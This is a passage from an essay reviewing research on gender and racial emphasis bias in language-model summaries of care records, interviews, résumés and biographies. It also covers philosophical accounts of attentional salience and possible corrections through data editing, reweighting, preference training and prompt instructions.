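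Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because Llama 3 went through the same procedure and its totals for women and men never differed by more than 1.3%. Rickman also repeated the analysis on about 400 synthetic case notes and again found that Gemma mentioned men's physical and mental health more than women's, while Llama 3 showed no difference.

Part of the gap may come from how Gemma opened its summaries. The word with by far the largest difference was "text", which Gemma used 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. It often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", while the man's began "Mr Smith has care needs". Under a tight length limit, the longer opening leaves less room for a diagnosis. Lack of space probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because subjective words were just as common for women as for men. Counting the health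 words separately at each length limit would help show how much of the gap it explains.

Tone is a less reliable guide than word counts here. Rickman considered three programs for scoring how positive a text is, and rejected one because it scored otherwise identical records about women and men differently. The other two both scored Gemma's summaries as more negative for men, which fits the greater attention to men's illnesses. But the correlation between their scores across all the summaries was only 0.09, so the two programs were hardly measuring the same thing.

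#### Did the preparation favour Llama 3?

Llama 3 corrected the records and rewrote them for the other gender, even though it was also one of the four models being tested. If it had changed the emphasis while swapping the gender, the two versions would no longer contain the same facts.

This is unlikely to explain Gemma's results. The paired texts matched in sentence length and used the listed words equally often, and the two remaining tone programs found no significant difference between them. Both sets also mixed originals with rewrites, so any change introduced by rewriting would partly cancel out.

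An advantage for Llama 3 itself is harder to rule out. All the texts had passed through it at least once, so they may have been unusually easy for it to process, and it may have copied more and selected less. The synthetic notes don't remove this doubt, because language models wrote those too. Rickman cites separate research in which Llama 3 also did better than Gemma on gender-swap tests, but another study found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content. The safest conclusion is that Llama 3 treated these records evenly. To test for an advantage, someone could prepare the same records with simple replacement rules or with a model that isn't being tested.

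A clear result for one model is weak evidence about another. In LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, Rickman notes that the research found problems in one model while organisations were deploying more models all the time. Two small models of the same generation gave opposite results, so a care service would have to test the model it uses.

### Life stories

Care records are mostly about needs. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) instead examined interviews in which people had decided for themselves what mattered. The interviews came from a long-running psychology study that asks American adults to describe their lives as the chapters of a book. The 154 interviews averaged about 3,500 words, so a summary had to leave out far more than in Rickman's study. Of the participants, 64% were women, 57% were white and the rest were Black.

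Three small open models, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, summarised each interview five times and listed the person's core values. The researchers then repeated this with one added sentence stating that the interviewee was, for example, a Black woman. The added sentence was always true, and the interview stayed the same. For each value, such as "hard work", they calculated:

shift = share of interviews where it appears with the label − share where it appears without the label

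A value counted as appearing if any of the five summaries listed it.

With the label, Llama 3.1 8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Llama 3.2 3B listed perseverance less often for Black women. All three models listed personal growth, growth or self-awareness less often for Black men.

Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that the differences they found are often small. They also made 240 comparisons, covering the 20 most common values for each of three models in four groups, so about a dozen would pass a 5% threshold by chance. The result for Black men is the most convincing because it appeared in all three models, though in slightly different words.

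The label may also have affected the summaries because a user who states someone's race when requesting a summary implies that race is relevant. The experiment therefore shows how a model behaves when the user mentions race and gender. A model that infers them from the interview might behave differently.

Subbiah and colleagues compared the unlabelled summaries with the interviews. In all three models, the shift towards warmer language was greater for Black men than for some other groups, while white men's summaries showed the greatest relative increases in competence. This matches familiar stereotypes, but it is weaker evidence than a swap because each group told different stories. The scoring tools may also handle some people's ways of speaking better than others'.

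#### What the psychologists noticed

Three psychology researchers (a doctoral student and two undergraduates) read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries about Black people, and gender stereotypes more often in summaries about men than about women. Each combination of race and gender included only two people, so one unusual life story could produce a difference. Agreement between the raters was also moderate (average kappa 0.44).

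In their written comments, they repeatedly noted that the models left out or played down painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death. In another, a father's murder appeared as a plain fact. One woman had spoken at length about being molested as a child, and the summary did not mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the models to avoid the subject.

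These omissions can be a salience bias even if they affect every group equally, because the standard is the emphasis that the speakers gave their own lives. The models departed from that emphasis in a consistent direction. They also favoured resilience, family and personal growth, which they listed more often than any other values. In a similar case, a man described doing well at school before family problems contributed to his addiction, but a model wrote that his whole life had revolved around addiction. That is a factual error as well as one of emphasis, and it began when the model left out the years before his addiction.

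The psychologists mistakenly thought the summaries covered the whole interview, when the models had seen only the section on life chapters. The researchers therefore discarded two questions, on comprehensiveness and significant omissions, and removed comments about material from other sections. The remaining comments still showed the pattern, but nobody counted how often a model omitted a painful event or checked whether this happened more for some groups. Researchers could do both fairly simply with a codebook.

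### Do newer and larger models do the same?

Rickman's study and the one by Subbiah and colleagues both used small models because the texts were private. The interviews could not be sent to a company's servers, and the care records had to stay on limited hardware in a secure environment. The most realistic records have therefore been the hardest to test with the largest models, and studies of larger models mostly use invented people or published text.

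*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) repeated Steen and Markert's news test on eight models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. Larger models were not fairer on this test. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is fairer, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored highest, at 0.75, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.43 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.30.

GPT-4.1's score combines inclusion with the gender of people the model adds. In Steen and Markert's study, nearly all the bias was in the additions, so the score does not show that GPT-4.1 leaves women out of summaries. Their measure of additions also ignores how many there are, so a model that adds three people, all men, does as badly as one that adds three hundred men. A very accurate model could therefore get a poor score from a few mistakes.

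For *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) worked with the Dutch employment agency UWV and gave 176,400 summarisation prompts in English and Dutch to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The prompts contained requests, such as loan or visa applications, with points for and against. The researchers varied the applicant's age, gender and background, masked demographic words in the summaries, and had the model decide each case from the masked version. These decisions showed little bias, apart from differences by age for GPT-3.5 in English. But when the same models decided from the original requests, they favoured women, younger people and applicants from some backgrounds, including African Americans.

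A model can therefore make biased decisions about people and still summarise them evenly. But the original texts averaged only 120 words, so there was little to drop. Masking also hides differences in how often summaries mention an attribute, which is the kind of emphasis that matters most for marked attributes. If GPT-4o had stated the age of every 65-year-old and no 25-year-old, masking would have removed the evidence.

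#### Résumés

Recruiters may read a model's summary instead of the résumé, and several studies have tested whether the applicant's name changes that summary. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared summaries from six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on reading ease, reading time, subjectivity and two measures of how favourable the language was. Changing the applicant's gender almost never produced a significant difference. Changing the applicant's race produced one in up to about 20% of tests, though Command-R showed no racial differences.

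The racial result needs some caution because the researchers changed more than names. They also added awards, clubs and volunteering that reflected the applicant's background, so the model had different facts to summarise. The count of significant tests also shows only how often summaries differ, not by how much or in which attributes.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) separated the facts in a summary from the evaluation. The researchers built 1,073 artificial résumés from official descriptions of job tasks, paired them with real job advertisements, and gave each applicant eight names suggesting different combinations of race and gender. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote nearly a million summaries. Each summary had to contain three sentences of facts from the résumé and one on how well the applicant suited the job,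 with no names or gendered pronouns.

The facts hardly changed with the applicant's name. The researchers sorted the tasks in each sentence into analytical, managerial, operational and social work, and each category's share shifted by less than 2%. The fourth sentence was usually stable too, but occasionally changed a lot. Summarising the same résumé for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote "the ability to direct staff" when the applicant had an Asian woman's name and "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" when the applicant had a Black man's name. Only the second wording sounds like a record of work the applicant had done.

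These changes did not consistently help or hurt any group, so an auditor who compared only group averages would miss that the same applicant could get a noticeably different sentence under another name.

#### How much changes when nothing changes?

A difference between summaries of two texts means little unless we know how much repeated summaries of the same text differ. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) criticises medical audits for rarely making this kind of comparison. It cites audits of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. If repeating the same question changed 9% of answers, the 9.9% would be almost entirely noise.

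Nghiem and colleagues ran each résumé twice with the same name and treated a difference as large if it exceeded 95% of the differences between these repeats. In the three open models, swapping the name produced large differences in the fourth sentence more often than repeating the request did. In GPT-4o-mini, the two rates were close. But most of the affected résumés were ones that the model summarised inconsistently anyway. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a name swap made a large difference, repeating the request with the same name did too.

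Nghiem and colleagues' baseline is probably too low. They set the models to pick the most likely word every time, so repeated runs differed only through small quirks of computation, and any change to the input might have had a larger effect. A fairer baseline would replace one Black woman's name with another's. They do report that swaps between racial groups caused large differences more often than swaps within one, which suggests that the names' associations matter. However, swaps between racial groups changed the surname as well as the first name, while swaps within a group changed only the first name, so some of the extra effect may come from changing more of the text.

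#### Debates and news summaries

A fact's position in the source may also affect whether the summary includes it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) cites earlier research in which models did not attend equally to every part of their input. It tests whether summaries represent speakers with equal accuracy regardless of party, language or place in the speaking order. When two real records are compared, an illness on page three of a woman's notes might be missing from her summary simply because of where it appeared. A swapped pair avoids this problem because every fact stays in the same place.

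Models can also add framing that affects both versions equally, so no swap would reveal it. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) measured framing in news summaries from 27 models and found it was often more common than in summaries written by people. Their benchmark covers news in general, so it doesn't show how much of the extra framing concerned individuals.

There is little evidence of large, consistent gender differences in which facts a summary keeps, though Gemma is the clearest exception. But most of these studies measured tone, length or whether a person was named. Only Rickman's study changed a person's gender and counted words describing that person's health and appearance. The newest models tested date from 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them.

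### Where the differences come from

A swapped pair shows that the name or gender changed the summary, but not where the model learned to respond that way. None of these studies searched the training text or retrained a model on altered text, so they cannot establish that Gemma learned its emphasis from how people write about ill men and women.

Some details suggest that the gender difference in Gemma's summaries was not simply inherited from web text. Gemma and Llama 3 were both trained largely on such text, so if most writers describe men's illnesses more fully, both models should do the same, but only Gemma did. The companies may have selected different text, or the difference between the models may have arisen in post-training. Gemma often began summaries with "The text describes", which suggests post-training, because a social worker would hardly start a case note that way but an example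 answer to a summary request easily could. That would explain where the phrase came from, but not why Gemma used it so much more for women.

The results for politicians are a better clue. The three models in Zhou and Tan's study that wrote their own sentences had all trained on the same CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, published between 2007 and 2015. Biden was vice president for most of that period, and Trump had not yet taken office. The models' habits fit those dates well, but the models had also trained on other text, and the researchers didn't test whether later articles would have changed the result.

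Rickman's code and synthetic case notes are public, so other researchers could run the same test on OLMo at each stage of its training. If the base version's summaries already included more of the men's illnesses than the women's, they could search the corpus for phrases such as "complex medical history" and count how often each describes a woman or a man. If the difference appeared only after training on example answers, they could look for it in those examples. Either way, they would need to retrain the model on altered text to confirm the cause.

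## When emphasis on an attribute is a fault

The fault was obvious when Gemma replaced a woman's illnesses with "health complications", because a care manager needs to know what the illnesses are. The fault in a profile that mentions a surgeon's children is harder to explain. No writer can avoid emphasis, since even describing a scarf as orange and blue puts one colour first, as the philosopher Ella Whiteley notes in *Order-Based Salience Patterns in Language*. A critic of the profile therefore needs a standard for acceptable emphasis.

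### A woman first, a philosopher second

*A Woman First and a Philosopher Second* (Whiteley, 2023) starts from complaints from people who feel that others see them mainly as members of a group. The painter Jean-Michel Basquiat said, "I am not a Black Artist. I am an artist." Monica Esopi, a doctoral student in chemical engineering, was relieved to join a department where colleagues no longer saw her as a woman first. Nathan Liu was still "the blind kid" to other people, even though he got perfect grades, acted in plays and joined clubs.

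None of them denies belonging to the group, and they may object even when no one believes anything false about them. Whiteley explains their complaint in terms of attention, which the philosopher Sebastian Watzl describes as organising the mind so that some of its contents are more central than others. Two colleagues can agree on every fact about a philosopher, yet one may think first of her gender and the other of her work.

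Attention can be of the wrong kind, such as leering, or the wrong amount, either too much (a *surplus*) or too little (a *deficit*). A surplus or deficit can be absolute, as when colleagues think only of a woman's gender or ignore her work entirely, or relative, as when they notice both but give her gender more weight. Because most of the complaints contain words like "first" rather than "only", Whiteley diagnoses a "relative attentional surplus on the wrong property".

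Such a surplus can damage a philosopher's career, but Whiteley argues that it can also be wrong in itself. People deserve respect as agents who reason, have a personality and choose their own goals. One way to show that respect is to attend mainly to traits that express these capacities, such as a career someone chose and worked at. In a philosophy department, a woman's gender usually doesn't express them, so colleagues who think of it first disrespect her slightly, even if this has no further effect.

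The argument works better for some attributes than others. Monika Korra, a Norwegian athlete, did not choose to be raped, and she has said that she wants people to know her as a runner. Maren Holt presumably chose to have children, and may consider them a bigger part of who she is than her research prize. By this argument, a profile that opens with her children need not disrespect her.

A later proposal covers Maren's case better. Whiteley (2024), in *Attentional discrimination and victim testimony*, suggests that two groups are unequal if people systematically attend to the more meaningful features of one and the less meaningful features of the other. The objection to Maren's profile would then be that the model treats children as central to who she is but not to who Martin is.

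According to the same article, Whiteley found the complaints by searching blogs, newspapers and books for terms such as "first and foremost" in people's descriptions of how others saw them. The results show that some people experience the problem, but not how many. These people may also be objecting to several things at once. Liu, for example, felt that his teachers wanted to hide disabled students in special classrooms, which is worse than overemphasising disability.

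#### Can a text without a mind behind it do this?

A language model's emphasis can harm Maren even if the model has no beliefs about her. Whiteley (2022), in *Harmful salience perspectives*, distinguishes salience in language from salience in the mind, and argues that the first tends to produce the second. If two newspaper articles list the same costs and benefits of Brexit but one headlines a cost and the other a benefit, their readers will tend to remember different things. A profile could direct readers' attention in the same way, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

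*Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, by the philosopher Jessie Munton, argues that some prejudice is entirely a matter of which information about a group comes to mind most easily. A person can be prejudiced in this sense without any explicit belief or feeling about the group.

A skewed profile could harm Maren without anyone having wronged her. *Rumination and Wronging* (Saint-Croix, 2022) distinguishes harming people from wronging them. A referee who falls into a coma before reviewing a paper may harm its author but has not wronged them, because the referee had no control over what happened. The developer's responsibility for a skewed profile would likewise depend on whether it could have prevented the skew.

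### Noticing the trait but not the person

Whiteley separates attention to a trait from attention to the person who has it, so this argument does not recommend paying less attention to people whom others already overlook. Lecturers drawing up a philosophy reading list tend to think of men first, so women get too little attention as individuals. When a woman does come to mind, her gender stands out because it is unusual in the field, whereas critics rarely call anyone a "white artist". Women in philosophy therefore need more attention as philosophers and less attention to their gender.

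An auditor has to measure how often a model names women separately from how often it draws attention to their gender. A model could name as many women as men in a list of leading surgeons and still introduce every woman as a "woman surgeon".

### Objections and replies

Sometimes a person's race, gender or body is the relevant fact. A journalist may point out that a chief executive is Black to show how hard it is for Black people to reach such positions. A doctor concentrates on a patient's body because the patient wants to get well. Whiteley agrees that context matters, and suggests that the emphasis does no wrong in some of these cases and does a small wrong for the sake of a larger benefit in others.

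Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, thinks this reply concedes too much. If the same pattern of attention is harmless in one setting and harmful in another, attention itself is not what matters. Wu thinks that to attend to something is to select it in order to respond to it, so we should judge attention by the response it serves. Thinking about a colleague's gender while writing a paper with her about gender need not harm her, but thinking about it when choosing conference speakers can. Wu also considers "surplus" a metaphor until someone specifies what to measure, and suggests measuring how long the attention lasts, how often it recurs and in which situations.

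These suggestions are easy to apply to text, because researchers can count words and mentions and usually know what a text is for. Whiteley's argument is still useful, though, because Wu needs a reason why a philosopher's gender should not decide whether she speaks at a conference, and respect for her work is a good one.

Some people want others to notice an attribute first. Whiteley acknowledges that some disabled people are happy to be seen as "disabled first" but object to how the public treats disability. Gender can also express a person's choices, for example if she campaigns for women in her profession. So the argument doesn't imply a fixed list of attributes that writers should play down.

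A person's wishes about what others notice don't settle every case. In one of Whiteley's examples, a white man wants everyone to notice his carefully oiled beard, and people probably don't wrong him if they fail to. In *Harmful salience perspectives*, a woman called Chun wants people to notice her figure before her personality, and she may have absorbed a sexist ideal that harms her. Even if that is true of Chun, the argument is dangerous to use often because it lets a critic overrule the person described.

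In *Making Womanness Striking*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Whiteley worries that projects meant to counter exclusion can reinforce the emphasis they are trying to correct. One such project is *The Philosopher Queens*, a book about women philosophers that Rebecca Buxton and Lisa Whiting produced after finding almost no women in the philosophy sections of bookshops. When they went back after publication, they found it under women and gender studies.

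The post supports this worry with an experiment by Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that has a body like ours and behaves like us but isn't conscious. But philosophers were more inclined to imagine rotting bodies when they heard about "zombies" than when they heard about "duplicates". The phrase "woman philosopher" may likewise bring up old associations, even in a book that rejects them. As Whiteley says, this is a hypothesis. A bookseller could also have put the book under women's studies simply because it is about women.

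One alternative in the post is to make men's gender more noticeable, so that being a man no longer passes as the default. This matters for correcting a model that states gender more often for women than for men, because it could end the difference either by no longer writing "woman surgeon" or by writing "male surgeon" just as often.

Whiteley argues that even slight overemphasis deserves attention because it is hard to notice, people who do notice it fear seeming oversensitive, and repeated instances add up. The last reason seems especially strong for language models, since one model may describe thousands of surgeons with the same skew.

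### Four standards for one profile

Suppose Maren and Martin Holt are two real surgeons with identical records, and their hospital publishes profiles to help patients choose between surgeons. In each 200-word fact sheet, 20 words are about the surgeon's children. Maren wants her profile to mention her children so that trainees can see that surgeons have families, but Martin wants his children left out. Four plausible standards for writing a 120-word profile would lead to different results.

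| Standard | Maren's children | Martin's children |
|---|---|---|
| Match the source | about 12 words | about 12 words |
| Treat groups alike | same as Martin's | same as Maren's |
| Mention only what the task needs | leave out | leave out |
| Follow the person's wishes | mention | leave out |

No pair of profiles can satisfy all four.

*Matching the source* keeps a model from adding its own skew but preserves any skew already in the source. A faithful summary of the twelve texts about Hanne Verbeek would be mostly about her trial for drink-driving.

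A model that mentions women's children more often than men's would fail the standard of *treating groups alike*. But the standard doesn't determine how often a model should mention children, since mentioning them in every profile would meet it as well as mentioning them in none. It can also be too rigid when an attribute matters more for one group. For example, readers of a story about a police shooting may have more reason to ask about the victim's race if the victim was Black.

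*Mentioning only what the task needs* fits Wu's view that we should judge attention by its purpose. Patients need to know about the operations, and perhaps the prize. A page for recruiting trainees might have more reason to mention the children. But a chatbot asked "Who is Maren Holt?" has to guess why the user wants to know. A strict version of this standard would also remove the sailing and anything else that made the profile sound like it was about a particular person.

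*Following the person's wishes* avoids that guess but, unless somebody asks her, requires guessing what she wants. Guessing from her gender that she would want her children mentioned would be a stereotype association. Her wishes also can't always be the deciding factor. For example, Verbeek might want her conviction left out of a report for a company that is hiring drivers.

Following people's wishes can also conflict with treating them equally across a whole website. If most of the women asked the hospital to mention their children and most of the men asked it not to, the site would present women as mothers and men as surgeons, even though the hospital had applied the same rule to everyone.

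No single standard is enough, but each has its use. The task should determine which facts a profile must include. Where the task leaves a choice, such as whether to mention children or sailing, the person's wishes seem the best guide. Comparing profiles of women and men can then show whether the writer judges relevance differently for each group. Matching the source makes most sense when the task is to represent a document faithfully.

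On this view, Gemma's phrase "health complications" is a fault because the record named the illnesses, the care manager needed to know them, and the model named them when describing the man. It is less clear whether the emphasis on Maren's children is a fault, but the hospital could settle that by asking her.

### How newsrooms decide

Journalists' rules for mentioning a person's attributes mostly depend on what the story needs. Under the Editors' Code of Practice, which the regulator IPSO enforces for most British newspapers, journalists must leave out details of a person's race, religion, sexual orientation, illness or disability unless they are genuinely relevant to the story.

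The Associated Press, an American news agency whose stylebook many other newsrooms use, allows reporters to state the race of a suspect or missing person if they have a detailed description that doesn't rely on race alone. Once the police have found the person, race is no longer relevant, and reporters should remove it.

In 2021 the agency went further on criminal history and stopped naming suspects in brief stories about minor crimes when it didn't expect to cover the case again. Such stories stay online, and readers may never learn how the case ended. If the papers that covered Verbeek had followed a similar policy in 1999, some might have left out her name, and a model would have less text connecting her with drink-driving.

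Advice on how to describe disabled people has moved towards asking them. EARN, an American network that advises employers, used to recommend phrases such as "person who is blind" because they emphasise that disabled people are "first and foremost" people. Critics objected to this style, and Whiteley reports that EARN later removed that explanation and simply suggested asking people which wording they prefer.

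Editors apply a relevance rule to one article at a time, so they can miss a pattern across many articles. This weakness matters for models too. Reporters at liberal outlets could probably have defended each decision to state the race of someone killed by police, even though they stated it far more often for Black victims. The rules described here also mainly cover whether to mention an attribute, not whether to open with it.

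### Does emphasis change readers' judgements?

If emphasis harms people partly through its effect on readers, the size of that effect matters. The 1999 candidate experiments can't isolate the effect of emphasis, because they also varied the content.

An experiment by Susanne Bruckmüller and colleagues (2012), which Whiteley describes, came closer to changing emphasis alone. Some participants explained how women lead differently from men, and others how men lead differently from women. The first group endorsed more gender stereotypes, such as that men are decisive and women emotional, although both questions concern the same difference. But people rather than a language model wrote the questions, and the participants judged groups rather than individuals.

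Most evidence on framing in AI-written text concerns issues rather than people, or does not measure effects on readers. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) examines how models change the framing of documents they summarise, which could bias users. It cites an experiment by Abels and colleagues (2024) in which altered headlines had a framing effect on people making collective decisions. It also cites research in which experts accepted language models' suggestions with little revision, so a model's emphasis could easily end up in a professional's report. Pastorino and Moosavi found elevated rates of framing in summaries about science and public health, but did not measure the effect on readers.

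*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) tested judgements of people by having participants assess candidates whose profiles showed a real, retouched or AI-generated face. Separate raters had scored the faces for attractiveness on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the AI-generated ones an average of 5.75 and the real ones 2.99. Participants put forward 84.8% of candidates with AI-generated faces for interview and 82.5% of those with real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.265).

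The effect on other candidates was clearer. Participants who had seen AI-generated faces rated the same real candidates lower on all three measures, while retouched photographs had no clear effect. AI output can therefore affect how people judge someone it doesn't depict. But seeing an attractive face is a different kind of influence from reading about a person's criminal conviction in the first sentence of a description.

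None of these experiments gave readers two AI-written descriptions of one person with the same facts in a different order. Researchers could do this by having a model write both accounts of Hanne Verbeek, showing each reader one at random, and asking the next day who she is and how much they would trust her to rebuild a bridge. They would need about 390 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust of a fifth of a standard deviation. A third version that omits the conviction would separate the effect of mentioning it from the effect of mentioning it first.

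## Ways to correct the emphasis

Suppose a hospital wants its model to stop emphasising Maren Holt's children more than Martin's. Editors could change the texts that models learn from, the developer could change the training, or the hospital could change its own instructions. Edited texts may slightly improve many later models. A new instruction works the same day, but only for that hospital's profiles.

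### Editing and adding biographies

If Wikipedia's editors followed Sun and Peng's rule of keeping personal events out of career sections, they would move Loretta Young's elopement to "Personal Life" without losing any facts.

To follow the rule, an editor needs a section to move the elopement to. Of the 10,412 celebrities in Sun and Peng's collection, only 3,429 had articles with a "Personal Life" section. Some of the other articles use headings such as "Background and Family", but many would need a new section, and a new heading can itself draw attention to someone's family. Sun and Peng did not test whether the rule changes what readers or models take from an article.

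Other editors try to add the women who are missing. Volunteers in the Women in Red project write new Wikipedia articles about women, and *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* reports that a lack of online sources is one of their main obstacles. The paper describes a program that drafts biographies section by section. It searches the web for the person's name, occupation and section heading, writes the section, and then chooses the next heading. The search results for 1,527 women overlapped with their existing articles by 24.9% on average, compared with 39.8% for a random sample of biographies. The women's set deliberately included scientists and women from Africa and Asia, so gender alone may not explain the gap. But a draft based on a few sources will emphasise whatever those sources emphasise.

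New articles also don't guarantee better emphasis. A thousand new biographies that all open with "the first woman to" would teach models about more women while making them more likely to mention the women's gender. Wikipedia is only one of many sources, and Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments suggest that a corrected article may have little effect if other websites keep the old emphasis.

### Changing the training text

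A developer can edit its own copy of the training text. The best-known method is *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds copies of sentences with an attribute swapped, such as "he" for "she". The reasoning, given in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), is that an unbiased model should produce the same result for both sentences in a matched pair. The developer can train on both versions or only on the swapped one. A variant called counterfactual data substitution swaps the attribute in randomly chosen sentences instead of adding copies.

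Simple swaps can damage a model's grasp of language. They rely on word lists, and Tokpo and Calders (2023) argue in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* that these lists produce ungrammatical text and miss any word that isn't listed. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to limit the damage in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. They swapped the gender words in a collection of news commentary, had Llama 3 rewrite each sentence with more context, and discarded the 30% of rewrites whose meaning was most uncertain to the model being trained. In the table, the stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

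| Model and training | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, unchanged | 60.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT, simple swaps | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| BERT, swaps with added context | 57.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2, unchanged | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, simple swaps | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, swaps with added context | 56.1 | 75.3 |

For BERT, simple swaps lowered language ability by more than eleven points and removed little of the bias. Adding context avoided most of that loss. But these tests measured stereotypes in small, mostly old models, and they don't show whether a model would mention a surgeon's children less often. The added context could also introduce a new skew if Llama 3 adds different details for women and men.

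#### What a swap leaves in place

Swapping gender words never adds, removes or moves an event. In a swapped copy of the article about Loretta Young, the elopement would interrupt the account of a male actor's career, and in the original it would still interrupt the account of hers.

Swapped copies can balance the corpus on average, but only for the words that the developer swaps. Suppose a corpus has 100 profiles of women, 60 of which mention children, and 100 profiles of men, 40 of which do. The developer adds a copy of each with the pronouns swapped but the names unchanged. Children now appear in 50% of the profiles that use "she" and 50% of those that use "he", but they still appear in 60% of the profiles that open with a woman's name and 40% of those that open with a man's. A model can therefore still learn the old difference from a name such as Maren. Swapping names too would solve this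 for invented people, but it would make articles about real people false.

Recommendation letters show how much of a text can depend on gender without using gendered words. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, took 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology programme, hid the names, and changed every male pronoun, title and family word to its female equivalent. They then trained classifiers to guess the applicant's gender. The best accuracy was 68%, slightly worse than guessing "man" every time, because 69% of the letters were about men.

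Alexander and colleagues report that prediction was still better than chance, and they put more weight on a balanced score, which counts women and men equally. The classifiers associated words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" with women. When the researchers removed the most predictive words and retrained the classifiers, accuracy fell by up to 5.5% and the balanced score by up to 2.7%, but the remaining words still carried some information about gender. They also cite a study of written feedback to medical students in which feedback to women more often contained words about family and children, which changing "she" to "he" would not remove.

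#### Reweighting and reordering

*Reweighting* changes how much each document counts in training. In the example where 60% of women's profiles and 40% of men's mention children, the developer could bring both rates to 50%. Women's profiles that mention children would get a weight of 0.83 and those that don't would get 1.25, while men's profiles would get 1.25 and 0.83 respectively. Reweighting works on names as well as pronouns because it doesn't edit the documents.

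Reweighting becomes risky when the rates for two groups are far apart. If writers mention children for 50% of mothers and 2% of fathers, bringing both rates to 26% means giving the few profiles that mention a father's children 13 times the normal weight. The model might then memorise those particular fathers. Reweighting also requires someone to label each document for what it mentions and, ideally, for what is true of the person. Another reason for caution is that in the grammar experiment in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, adding examples of an unusual form changed the model less than adding examples of the usual one. No comparable experiment has shown how well reweighting works for descriptions of people.

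Changing the mention rate doesn't change the order of facts. To vary the order, the developer can shuffle the sentences in each document, or have a model rewrite the document in several orders. Allen-Zhu and Li showed that varied order makes facts easier for a model to recall from a person's name. A model trained on the facts of Verbeek's life in several orders should therefore recall her bridge more easily, even if most reporters wrote about her conviction first.

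*Where is the answer?* (2024), a study of how a fact's position in a training document affects recall, warns that shuffling sentences can remove the context a sentence depends on and doesn't change the order within a sentence. One account of Verbeek mentions her conviction, then continues, "It dates from 1999, and she was fined." If shuffling moved that sentence after the one about the bridge, she would appear to have been fined for building it. Rewriting the text avoids this problem, but the rewriting model may add its own emphasis.

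Shuffling involves a trade-off in summarisation too. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that training on shuffled documents could make models less dependent on where evidence appeared, but the models produced worse evidence and citations. The study did not look specifically at descriptions of people. Random order can also put the emphasis in the wrong place, since a profile that opens with a randomly chosen fact will sometimes open with a criminal conviction.

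### Rewarding relevance in post-training

During preference training, a developer could show raters two profiles based on the same fact sheet and ask which would be more useful to a patient choosing a surgeon. This should teach the model to put operations before children, but it may not make the model treat Maren and Martin alike. With the formula for sharpening, we can calculate the odds that a profile mentions the children:

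new odds = (old odds)^γ × exp[(quality with children − quality without) / β]

With a γ of 3, sharpening alone turned mention rates of 60% and 40% into 77% and 23%. If raters dislike irrelevant mentions of children equally in both surgeons' profiles, and this cuts the odds of a mention to a tenth of what they were, the rates fall to 25% for Maren and 3% for Martin. The gap in percentage points is smaller, but the odds for Maren are still more than eleven times those for Martin, as they were before the penalty.

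The reward has to depend on both profiles to reduce that ratio. Raters could see Maren's and Martin's profiles side by side and prefer pairs in which both profiles include the same relevant facts. They should also have a written definition of relevance, because people tend to prefer typical text, and a typical profile of a woman may mention her children. A developer could give the same definition to a model that does the rating, as a principle more specific than the existing rules against misleading emphasis.

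In the closest experiment, *Auto-Search and Refinement* (2025) uses preference data, without retraining the model, to search automatically for short instructions that reduce gender bias when added to a request. It also found that instructions written by hand for this purpose lowered the quality of answers. It targets gender bias in general, so it does not show whether preference training can teach a model which facts about a person to put first.

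### Instructions when the model is used

The easiest correction is to ask the model to be fair. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, tested this on biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters. They classified each sentence as *agentic* (presenting the person as taking charge) or *communal* (presenting them as helping others). For each group, they calculated the difference between the percentages of the two kinds of sentence. Their score measures how much this difference varied between groups defined by gender, race or both. A score of 0 would mean the model used the same balance of agentic and communal sentences for every group. The table shows the average score before and after they added an instruction to avoid bias in such language.

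| Text | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 50.7 → 29.9 | 50.6 → 24.9 | 37.1 → 58.9 |
| Professor reviews | 24.6 → 37.6 | 49.4 → 79.4 | 92.9 → 14.1 |
| Reference letters | 27.9 → 39.1 | 37.5 → 66.9 | 40.4 → 29.1 |

The instruction helped in four cases and made things worse in five. Sometimes it reversed the bias. In ChatGPT's reviews of white professors, men led by 5.6 points in agentic language before the instruction, and women led by 16.8 points after it. The study tested models from 2023 and 2024 and measured how they portrayed people, not which known facts they selected. But a newer model writing one letter still can't compare it with the others.

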